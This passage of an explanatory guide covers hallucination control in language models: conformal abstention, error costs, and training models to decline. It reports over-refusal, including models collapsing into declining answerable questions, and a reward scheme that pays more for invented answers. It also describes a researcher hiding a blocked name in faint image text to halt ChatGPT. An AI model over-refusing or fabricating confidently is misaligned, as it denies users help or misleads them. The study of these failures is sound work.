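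### Conformal abstention

A threshold that worked on 1,000 test questions may have done so partly by luck. Conformal abstention is a way of choosing the threshold that comes with a mathematical limit on errors. In the version by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the firm collects *n* labelled questions, has the model answer and score each one, and counts the wrong answers that would get through at each possible threshold. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

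(wrong answers released + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the error rate that the firm will accept. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer will be wrong.

If the bank sets *α* at 7%, it can answer bands A and B, because (65 + 1)/1,001 is 6.6%. If it sets *α* at 5% and the threshold has to fall between two bands, it can answer only band A.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. With bands A and B, the bank meets its 7% limit although 9.3% of the answers that customers receive are wrong. A system that answered one question in ten and got half of those wrong would meet a limit of 5%.

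The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of calibration questions the firm might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) stresses that the true error rate can exceed the limit for the set a firm actually uses. A stricter version of the guarantee makes this unlikely by adding a margin to the measured error rate. For 90% assurance with 1,000 questions, a standard margin is √(ln 10/2,000), or 3.4 percentage points. To stay within 7%, the bank's test error rate could be no more than 3.6%, so it could answer only the questions in band A.

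Some methods limit the error rate among the answers given, which is usually what a customer cares about. One of them, COIN, does so with high probability, according to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026). But no choice of method can remove the need to decline. Kotte shows that if a model gets a share *μ* of all questions wrong and the firm wants at most a share *α* of its answers to be wrong, the system must decline at least

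(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of the questions. For the bank, with 21.5% wrong and a limit of 5%, this is 17.4%. A perfect score would reach that figure by declining nothing but wrong answers. The bank's score has to decline 50% to achieve the same error rate. The gap between 17.4% and 50% is what a better score could recover, and the 17.4% itself can fall only if the model answers better.

Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, task, score and error limit (5% to 20%). The best method certified only 80, mostly because the models made too many errors to begin with. Stronger models would do better. The calculation takes a minute, so a bank should do it before paying to build a system with a guarantee.

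### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means roughly that new questions resemble the calibration questions as if both had been shuffled together. Xie and colleagues say that real deployments rarely meet this condition. When the bank launches a new savings account, for example, the model answers questions about it with the confidence it learned from the old one. A score that used to correspond to 80% accuracy may then correspond to 60%.

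*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* bounds how much a change in the mix of questions can increase wrong answers. If a tenth of the questions are of a new kind and the rest are unchanged, the expected share of wrong answers can rise by at most 10 percentage points. For a bank with a limit of 7%, the expected share could therefore still reach 17%.

Kotte's experiments show that thresholds calibrated on one dataset can fail on another. With a target of 10% errors among the answers given, thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. The models got at least 40% of the new questions wrong, so these were severe tests. In a milder test, which split the data by publication date or source, thresholds missed their targets in 15 of 25 cases.

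A monitor that kept checking results, and declined whenever it could not confirm the error rate, had no failures on the same 16 transfers. But it needed to know whether the withheld answers would have been right, and Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the error rate under arbitrary change if it sees results only for released answers. The bank should therefore have someone label a random sample of withheld answers each week, as well as a sample of released ones. The withheld sample also measures over-abstention. A rise in unfamiliar questions, a new product or a model update is a good reason to recalibrate early.

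### Errors made with confidence

Even when nothing changes, the 25 errors in band A pass the threshold. They score as high as the band's 475 right answers, so raising the threshold would remove mostly right answers.

Repeated samples seldom expose learned falsehoods, as explained earlier, and several studies have measured how often they fail. In a pilot study, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave the identical wrong answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations. The failure rate is much higher when different wordings with the same meaning count as one answer. In Pawar and colleagues' test, all ten samples were grouped together for between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the dataset, so semantic entropy was zero for those questions. The 99% rate came from financial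 summaries with similar names and nearby figures.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew. Four common types of detection method all performed poorly on them, but using a second model's internal activity improved detection.

Rewording a question catches some errors that repeating it verbatim misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from those that recur under every wording. To catch errors that always recur, the software needs evidence other than the model's sampled answers.

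A probe can catch some errors that semantic entropy misses. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 4B gave many answers with almost no semantic entropy, some right and some wrong. A probe trained on labelled answers often rated the wrong answers in this group as riskier. On biomedical questions, semantic entropy and similar scores could not bring the error rate of Ministral 8B below 15% unless the system declined nearly every question. Adding the probe lowered that minimum error rate. The gains were less reliable on the hardest medical questions, and all four models tested were small.

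### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A single confidence score suits an answer with one fact. If a letter to a customer contains ten claims, each independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that the whole letter is right is only about 60%. Comparing whole letters also works poorly, because two correct letters may mention different facts and so seem to disagree.

The software can instead split the answer into claims and score each one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version of semantic entropy for this. The model answers the same prompt 25 more times, and a smaller model judges whether each new answer supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across these three groups.

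A firm that copies this should also check which group is largest, because the entropy is zero whether all 25 answers support the claim, all contradict it or none mentions it. The share of new answers that support the claim is easier to interpret, although a low share may only mean that the claim is a minor detail.

Claim-level scoring takes a lot of computation when it requires 25 extra letters and 25 judgements for every claim. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer probes that score long answers with less computation than repeated sampling, but they also require access to the model's internal activity. With a closed model, the bank could check only the claims that matter most, such as amounts, dates and conditions.

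The software can then remove a doubtful claim, mark it as uncertain, look it up or withhold the whole answer. It can safely remove a stray detail but not a condition, such as the retailer's rule on sale items. Each claim also needs its own threshold, since a wrong fee does more harm than a wrong branch name.

### What an error costs in two uses

The bank's customer assistant saves a £5 call with each right answer and costs £45 with each wrong one. Compared with answering everything, answering only band A loses 310 right answers, worth £1,550 in saved calls, and avoids 190 errors, which would have cost £8,550. The high threshold therefore saves the bank a net £7,000, although half of all customers now have to telephone.

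Suppose the bank also gives the model to its call-centre staff, who can check an answer against the policy while they talk. A right answer saves £2 of their time, and a wrong one wastes £2. The penalty is then 1 and the threshold is 50%, so the software should release answers in bands A, B and C, leaving only one question in ten unanswered.

That calculation assumes the staff notice the errors. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested people on questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost never said they did not know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence was nearly twice as high. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the effect but did not remove it.

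If the bank's staff pass on one wrong answer in five, and each of those costs £45, the average cost of a wrong answer is 0.8 × £2 + 0.2 × £45, or £10.60. That is 5.3 times the value of a right answer, which raises the threshold to 84%. The software should then release only band A, as in the customer assistant. A firm should measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it lowers a threshold because people check every answer.

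This sum leaves out other drawbacks of declining to answer. A customer may give up instead of calling, or ask a general chatbot that lacks the bank's terms. Even a large model can decline many answerable questions. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

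### How people react to refusals

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people a series of 18 responses from an AI system. Depending on the group, the system never, occasionally or often declined to answer, and its other responses were correct answers and hallucinations. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then hallucinations, then refusals, even though they noticed that the hallucinations were less accurate than the correct answers.

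Giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, made occasional refusals more acceptable but did not help when refusals were frequent. Participants also did not rate the answers from the system that declined some questions as more accurate than those from the system that always answered.

These results support a common commercial objection to high thresholds. If people dislike refusals and don't trust the remaining answers more, they will leave for a competitor that always answers, and the high threshold will not have made anyone safer.

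The experiment measured satisfaction with general questions, on which a wrong answer probably had no consequences for the participants, so it does not show that they would leave. A bank customer who acts on a wrong overdraft fee and the bank itself both discover the error later. Satisfaction ratings collected straight after the answer do not reflect this, which is also a reason not to choose a threshold by counting thumbs-up clicks.

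People at work may judge refusals differently. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers from more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports do not support an answer, the assistant says so, gives a brief reason and suggests another way to ask. The study ran for five months and included people in 116 countries. In 20 interviews, users said these refusals helped them understand what the assistant covered, and took them as a sign that it was trustworthy. However, this is weak evidence about keeping customers. The 2,259 people who registered sent only 3,797 queries in total, fewer than two each on average, and people who had given up on the assistant may have been less likely to agree to an interview.

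The objection is strongest for a free general chatbot. Errors mostly harm the user, while the firm loses when a visitor leaves, so the firm has a reason to set the threshold lower than its users would want if they knew the error rate. The objection is much weaker for a bank, which pays for both errors and calls. Business buyers can also run their own tests and choose a supplier for its low error rate, which an ordinary user cannot easily do.

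Firms can reduce refusals without accepting more errors by improving the model, the documents or the confidence score. They can also make refusals less annoying. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which bare refusals frustrated people more than replies that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. "I can't confirm the fee for transfers to Serbia, but the fee for transfers within the euro area is on this page, and a colleague can check the rest" is more useful than "I am unable to answer that question." The bank can test both wordings on real customers and count how many eventually get a correct answer from either the assistant or a colleague.

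## Training a model to decline

Instructions and thresholds work on a finished model, but a developer can instead train the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. Models quickly learn to say "I don't know", but learning when to say it is much harder.

### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

The simplest method is supervised training, in which the model imitates written examples. The developer asks the model thousands of questions with known answers, then builds training examples that keep the correct answer where the model was right and say "I don't know" where it was wrong. Researchers usually compare methods of this kind with R-Tuning, introduced in 2024. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues described earlier, training on labels like these removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost.

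However, the labels are crude. If the model gets a question right half the time, the question's label depends on chance. The labels also describe the model as it was before training, and they don't account for how serious an error would be, so a bank and a quiz app would end up with the same model.

### Three rewards

Reinforcement learning can take the harm of a wrong answer into account. The model writes several replies to the same question, often eight, and a program scores each against the known answer. Training then makes the replies with above-average scores more probable. Usually a right answer gets 1 point and everything else gets 0, which encourages guessing just as accuracy tests do. To teach abstention, the developer gives wrong answers a negative score and leaves "I don't know" at 0.

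Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 6 of 10 attempts. With a penalty of 1, ten attempts score 6 − 4 = 2 points, which is better than the 0 it would get by declining. With a penalty of 1.5 they score 0, and with a penalty of 3 they score −6, so declining is better. For a question it gets right 8 times in 10, answering scores better than declining until the penalty reaches 4. A model trained with a penalty of 3 should therefore learn to answer the easier question and decline the harder one. The threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*), as in the scoring rule, but training builds it into the weights.

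Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call this method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows results on 2,538 problems with 16 attempts at each. Some figures, including the scores per 100 problems, are calculated from the published ones.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
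|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each further error avoided, which makes sense only where errors are very harmful. The researchers chose which version of each model to keep using the same problems that produced these figures, so the figures may be slightly too favorable. They report the same trade-off on medical exam questions, including a set the model had not trained on.

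Mohamadi and colleagues also suggest asking the strictest model first and passing each question it declines to a more lenient one. On MATH, a chain ending with the penalty-1 model answered 88.5% of questions correctly and 6.9% incorrectly. The penalty-1 model alone performed about the same, so a firm would gain little from keeping several models for this purpose.

Repeating a question that a model declined can recover some correct answers. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers went from 77.5% right to 92.5% when the researchers repeated declined questions up to 64 times, while errors rose by about 4 points. The gain justifies the extra errors at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 9, the extra errors would outweigh the extra right answers, and a product that automatically retries every refusal would undo the training.

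### When the model stops answering altogether

A penalty can also teach a model to decline everything. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on the logic puzzles with penalties from 0 to 20. Penalties of 1 to 5 cut wrong answers from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but later declined only 10% of them. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

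Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, produced a similar collapse by changing the reward for declining. They trained two small models on about 8,000 medical exam questions, each with four options plus "I don't know", and kept the scores of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a reward of *r* for declining, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2, which gives the thresholds below.

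| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At −0.5 neither model declined, as expected, because a blind guess among four options reaches the 25% threshold. Granite collapsed between −0.25 and 0, while Qwen never did. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be noise, but a fall from 46% right to 15% is far too large for that.

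*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits these results. A model can collapse this way only if answering every question would lose points on average, which happens when its share of right answers is below the threshold. Granite got 47% right before training, so thresholds of 50% and 65% were too high for it. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above the highest threshold. On the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty reached about 84%, while penalties of 10 and 20 imply thresholds of 91% and 95%. The condition is not sufficient, since the MATH model trained with a penalty of 10 was also slightly below its threshold but kept answering most problems.

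When answering loses points on average, the quickest way for the model to improve its score is to decline more often in general. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, it also starts declining questions it can answer. Developers normally add a training term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. But Che and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, both this pull and the reward signal are multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Both therefore weaken as the model gets close to always declining, and it keeps declining even the questions it can answer.

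As a model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training log can appear to show steady improvement. Within ten training steps in one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was declining questions it could still solve. Developers should therefore track coverage, the share of questions the model answers, as well as reward during training.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found much the same with school mathematics. Their starting model was right in 70% of its answers, so the average answer broke even at a penalty of 2.34. No run collapsed when the rewards favoured answering more than this. When the rewards were strict enough, the model ended every run answering at most 20% of the test problems. The bank in the earlier example wants a penalty of 9 for a model that gets 78.5% of its questions right. That model breaks even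 at about 3.7, so training it directly with a penalty of 9 would be risky.

One remedy is to start with generous rewards for answering and tighten them once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested such a schedule on logic problems where a model could avoid the work by making an unchecked claim, rather than by saying "I don't know". The schedule kept the share of honest verdicts at 67% or more in three runs. Models trained on the final rewards from the start fell to 4–15% and recovered to at most 47%. Whether the schedule works as well for abstention is untested.

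Che and colleagues prefer to train the model to answer every question and state its confidence, *c*, rather than to decline. The model earns a reward for being right and a further score of 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, this score is highest on average when it states 70%. The deployer then applies a threshold to *c* outside the model, as in selective answering. In their experiments, this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

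The opposite failure is a model that never starts to decline. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that the model sometimes gives. Granite declined just 0.03% of MATH problems before training, and none after training with a reward of −0.25 for declining. To get round this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples that included "I don't know". That model got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong without this step. The more cautious model scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 3.9, but declining every question would then score better than either model, so on these figures the cautious model is never the best choice.

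### One model or one for each threshold

A firm that sells a model to many deployers cannot know how much harm an error does to each of them. *TIAR* (2026) points out that TruthRL, the training method compared with selective answering earlier, uses a penalty of 1, which fixes the threshold at 50%. A deployer who needs 90% would have to retrain the model or add a separate filter. A single model trained to adjust to a threshold given in the prompt would be more convenient.

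Early attempts to train one model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt largely failed. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on MATH with stated penalties from 0 to 10. It declined more often as the penalty rose, but its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models. A model trained with a single penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better. They concluded that training separate models was more reliable and suggested that the changing penalty had acted partly as noise during training.

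*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific reason why the model in an earlier attempt ignored the threshold entirely. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the average reward of a group of replies from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight replies to a question are wrong and the other six decline to answer, each wrong reply is 0.75 points below the average with a penalty of 1, and 6.75 points below with a penalty of 9. After the division, both figures become −1.73, so the size of the penalty no longer affects the training signal. Most groups contain only one or two different rewards, so the model rarely gets information about the penalty's size.

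Che and colleagues reach a related result for models that already decline most questions. If a group contains only one answer, the division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. A developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 intends a threshold of 82% but trains the model towards 50%, and the settings don't show the difference.

He and colleagues, working at ByteDance, left out the division. A threshold of 99% implies a penalty of 99, so without the division a few such questions can dominate training. They therefore gradually shrank both the rewards and the penalties for high thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer starts at 1 point and a wrong one at −9, and by the end of training these are 0.1 and −0.9. The ratio stays the same, so the break-even point does too.

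Two open Qwen3 models were trained on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with random thresholds, then tested on eight benchmarks. As the requested threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model declined between 19% and 49% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, it responded to threshold changes of one percentage point. These results are the clearest evidence so far that one model can learn to follow many thresholds.

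But 81% falls short of the 90% requested, and the shortfall was much larger on SimpleQA Verified, a test of hard factual questions. The larger model got only 8% of these right when it had to answer, so it should have declined nearly all of them at any threshold above 8%. Instead, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by 37 percentage points on average. Both models would have scored higher on this test, and on AA-Omniscience, by declining every question. He and colleagues say that missing knowledge leaves less room for control on such questions. That is a weak excuse, because a model that lacks the facts should decline.

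They also compared their method with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence and leaves outside software to decide whether to answer. With all benchmarks weighted equally, RLCR had the higher average score with the smaller model, and the new method had the higher score with the larger one. A deployer therefore loses little by choosing a model that reports its confidence, provided the reported figures are fine-grained enough. The RLCR model gave values only in steps of 10%, so thresholds of 91% and 99% had the same effect.

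### Training the model or checking its answers

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) asked whether it is better to train the answering model or a separate checker. They used Qwen3-14B and short factual questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and trained only on TriviaQA. The checker was a second copy of the model, trained to judge whether an answer was right, and the system showed only answers it scored above the requested threshold.

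The table averages the results at thresholds of 65% and 85%. At a threshold of *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t* points and a wrong one loses *t*. A model that always declines scores zero.

| System | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, out of answers | TriviaQA: score per 100 | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong, out of answers | NQ-Open: score per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | 57% | 74% | −27.9 |
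| Best of four reinforcement learning designs | 28% | 22% | 0.9 | 10% | 49% | −2.3 |
| Untrained, with a calibrated confidence filter | 20% | 23% | 2.4 | 11% | 64% | −3.1 |
| Untrained, with the trained checker | 31% | 15% | 4.2 | 10% | 43% | −1.2 |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more careful than the prompt alone did. On TriviaQA, the best reinforcement learning design scored below a simple filter on the untrained model's confidence, though it scored slightly above the filter on NQ-Open. The checker scored highest of the four systems on both sets. It was also faster to train, at 1.9 hours for three versions compared with 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement learning runs.

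The trained models barely responded to the threshold. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions they answered by about 2 percentage points, and the drop was about the same in a control group whose rewards ignored the threshold. Terven and colleagues used the small rewards, 1 − *t* and −*t*, from the start. In a separate test, He and colleagues found that these rewards alone fail to teach a model to distinguish thresholds, which may explain the result. The training was also short, at 504 questions per run. Although the study is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning cannot work, it gives a firm with a small budget fairly good reason to try a checker first.

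Automatic grading made every system look somewhat worse than it was. A person reviewed a non-random sample of 150 replies and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. The checker's advantage on TriviaQA remained after the corrections.

### What happens inside the model

Research into models' internal activity helps to explain why declining is hard to teach. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude has a default "can't answer" circuit, a group of connected internal features that leads it to decline unless a familiar name switches the circuit off. This works well when the model has also learned the facts it needs to answer. But a model may recognise a scientist's name without having learned about any of her papers, and if recognition alone switches off the circuit, the model will invent a paper.

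Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models from five families. Before writing the first token of a reply, a model scores every possible token. They compared the highest score among tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unsure", with the highest score among all other tokens. In 97.6% of cases, this comparison correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline. When a question was unanswerable, the scores usually shifted towards declining, but they still favoured an answer 27% of the time.

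The researchers then traced the decision to answer or decline to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. The components that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote declining act mainly in the last layers, often too weakly to reverse a decision to answer. Multiplying the output of the answering components by 10 almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but when the researchers multiplied the output of the declining components by 1,000, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

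Moderate changes only reduced one error by increasing the other. Strengthening the declining components cut the share of unanswerable questions answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used the activity of the same components did much better, raising the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and reducing unnecessary refusals to 12.7%. The models evidently contained useful information that their replies did not reflect, which is also why the probes described earlier work.

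The account is incomplete. Removing the answering components made the models answer more often, the opposite of what their name suggests, so these components do not simply turn answering on. The study also covers only unanswerable questions, so it does not explain why a model gives a wrong date when a right one exists. It remains unclear how a tendency to answer that builds up early fits with Anthropic's finding that declining is the default.

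Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied different reasons for declining. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that does not exist. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sides, called a direction, and added it to that activity or subtracted it, as Kumaran and colleagues did for confidence. They computed separate directions for unknown subjects, ambiguous questions and harmful requests, using 64 pairs for each.

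Itai and colleagues tested three directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, each corresponding to a different reason for declining. Adding a direction made the model decline more, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model decline less. Each direction also affected how often the model declined for the other two reasons, so the three have something in common. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests may therefore also make it guess more often about facts. Itai and colleagues did not test this, but running a hallucination test after every round of safety training would show whether it happens.

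### Declining without knowing when

Models trained to abstain often decline more questions without getting better at choosing which ones to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned to abstain, including Trust-Align 3B and 7B, on 1,000 questions, some of which were unanswerable. Training raised the 3B model's rate of declining unanswerable questions from 36% to 89%, and the 7B model's from 57% to 90%. But these two models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, while every other system attempted at least 79%.

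The models were about as accurate on the questions they attempted as they had been before training. The smaller model scored 52%, compared with 50% before, and the larger scored 57%, compared with 61%. Accuracy would have risen clearly if they had declined the questions they were least likely to get right. Before training, the smaller model had correctly answered 43% of the questions it later declined. The models had learned something about which questions were unanswerable, but little about which of the others they could answer correctly.

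Jha and colleagues relabelled a random 30% of the training answers as "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. Qwen then declined 21% of the medical questions, more or less at random: 65% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 67.5% when it answered everything. With reinforcement learning alone and a reward of 0.3 for declining, 82% of its answers were right. As with an instruction to decline, a firm should check that the model's accuracy on the questions it answers rises when it declines more.

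Some reward schemes penalize over-abstention directly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward of −1 for declining a question that has an answer, 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. For an unanswerable question, declining earns 0.3 points, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. The explanation is useful to a customer who forgot to mention an order date. But when a question has an answer, a wrong answer scores higher than a refusal. A bank's fee for a transfer to Serbia exists, so a model trained this way would get a higher reward for inventing the fee than for admitting that it does not know.

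Poor transfer to new subjects may be the most serious weakness for a deployer, whose questions will differ from the developer's. Terven and colleagues' checker was useful on TriviaQA, but on NQ-Open, which also consists of short factual questions, 43% of the answers it let through were wrong. The models that He and colleagues trained kept close to the threshold on the general-knowledge set used in training but missed it badly on obscure facts. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier transferred better, improving decisions on two new sets of questions for all twelve models they tried. But it only had to decide whether a question was answerable, which may transfer more easily than judging whether a particular fact is right.

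### Reasoning models

Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching the right final answer, often on problems that are all answerable. Results from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of questions that a model should decline, indicated that this training makes models worse at abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues cite it and several other studies with similar findings. They tested 11 leading models of the time with stated penalties of up to 100 and found that the reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no advantage.

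The problem persisted in some newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions, and attributed the reasoning models' weaker abstention to their reasoning training. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. The paper's remedy is to reward shorter reasoning. The models it trained had 4 to 8 billion parameters and included Qwen3-4B-Thinking and a small Nemotron 3.

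The largest products can use reasoning and still be cautious. With its reasoning setting on high, Gemini 4 Argon gave very few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. But AA-Omniscience tests facts that somebody knows, while AbstentionBench includes questions with false premises or missing details. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other, so a deployer should test on both.

### What developers promise

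OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, so that models can use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these values is honesty and transparency, which includes a model being truthful about its uncertainty.

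A general value of this kind cannot replace a threshold. A model can be truthful about its uncertainty by declining, by marking its answer as a guess, or by stating a probability, and these affect a bank's customers very differently. The value also does not specify how many right answers the model may give up to avoid one wrong one. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier what share of questions the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines at two or more thresholds, for both answerable and unanswerable questions.

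## Correcting errors after release and answering for them in court

Some false answers reach users despite every filter, instruction and threshold. The firm's response determines how many more people read the same falsehood and what the firm can prove if somebody sues.

Suppose a customer complains that the bank's assistant told her transfers to Serbia were free, and the bank then charged her £12.

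### From a report to a cause

The bank needs the whole conversation, because an earlier message may have led to the error. It should immediately save the logged time, model version, instructions and retrieved passages, before somebody edits the fee page or the supplier updates the model. Complaints also arrive by telephone and from lawyers, so staff should forward them to one team instead of sending people to an online form. If the error could be expensive, the assistant can pass all questions about transfer fees to staff in the meantime.

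Next, the bank repeats the conversation with the saved settings. If the error occurs in one answer in 20, a test of 20 runs has a 36% chance of missing it, and a test of 60 runs still has a 5% chance. Failing to reproduce an error is therefore a poor reason to close the report.

To find the cause, the bank changes one thing at a time. If the assistant answers correctly when given the fee page directly, the search was at fault. If it still answers "free", it has misread the page or answered from memory, or the page is wrong. The page might say "Transfers within Europe are free" when its author meant only the euro area. The bank should then rewrite that sentence, since a different model could make the same mistake.

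The bank should also search its logs for other customers who received the answer, then write to them and refund the fee where appropriate. A repair doesn't help somebody who has already relied on the error, as Air Canada's passenger had.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Who can make it | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source | The document's owner | Once the search index updates | No effect if the model ignores the source |
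| Block an output | Developer or deployer | Almost at once | Stops true answers and misses other wordings |
| Add an instruction | Developer or deployer | From the next conversation | The model may ignore it or change other answers |
| Retrain | Developer, or a deployer with an open-weight model | Days to months | Can introduce new errors |
| Remove learned information | Developer, or a deployer with an open-weight model | Days to months | Hard to confirm, and may damage related knowledge |

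Correcting the source is usually best when the source caused the error. If someone else owns the page, the firm can ask the publisher to correct it, and can exclude the page from the search until the publisher does.

An instruction such as "Transfers to Serbia cost £12" is quick to add, but it becomes false when the fee changes. After a hundred such corrections, the instructions contain a second fee list that nobody maintains. Instructions are better suited to rules that apply to many questions, such as "Ask for the destination country before quoting a fee."

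Retraining makes sense for a recurring type of error, such as ignoring exceptions in a table. It is a poor way to correct a single incorrect fee, because fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination elsewhere, as Gekhman and colleagues found.

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain text. The surest method is to delete the text and retrain the model from scratch, which takes about as much computation as the original training. Methods that need less computation train the existing model further to make the unwanted answers less probable, often including other examples to preserve the rest of its knowledge.

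A model can retain information after unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2025 conference paper, tested unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. When the researchers stored the weights with only 4 bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. A developer should therefore test the version that customers will use.

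Unlearning is also the wrong remedy for many hallucinations. It may help with a falsehood planted in the training data. But if the model generated a false accusation because it had learned little about a person, there is no document to unlearn, and removing the few true facts it did learn may lead to more fabrications about that person.

### ChatGPT's block on personal names

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer's name, which it said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

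ChatGPT had hallucinated that Hood was guilty in a bribery scandal, when in fact he had reported the bribery. It had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Blocking their names stopped ChatGPT from repeating these claims, but also from explaining that Hood was the whistleblower or writing a reference for any other Brian Hood.

The filter also let outsiders interrupt ChatGPT. One researcher hid the name "David Mayer" in faint type in an image, and ChatGPT stopped responding when it processed the image.

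A better filter blocks a claim about a subject rather than the whole subject, but it can still block correct answers. If the bank blocks every answer containing both "Serbia" and "free", customers will not learn that receiving money from Serbia is free. A second model that checks whether the answer gives a wrong fee for outgoing transfers would be more precise.

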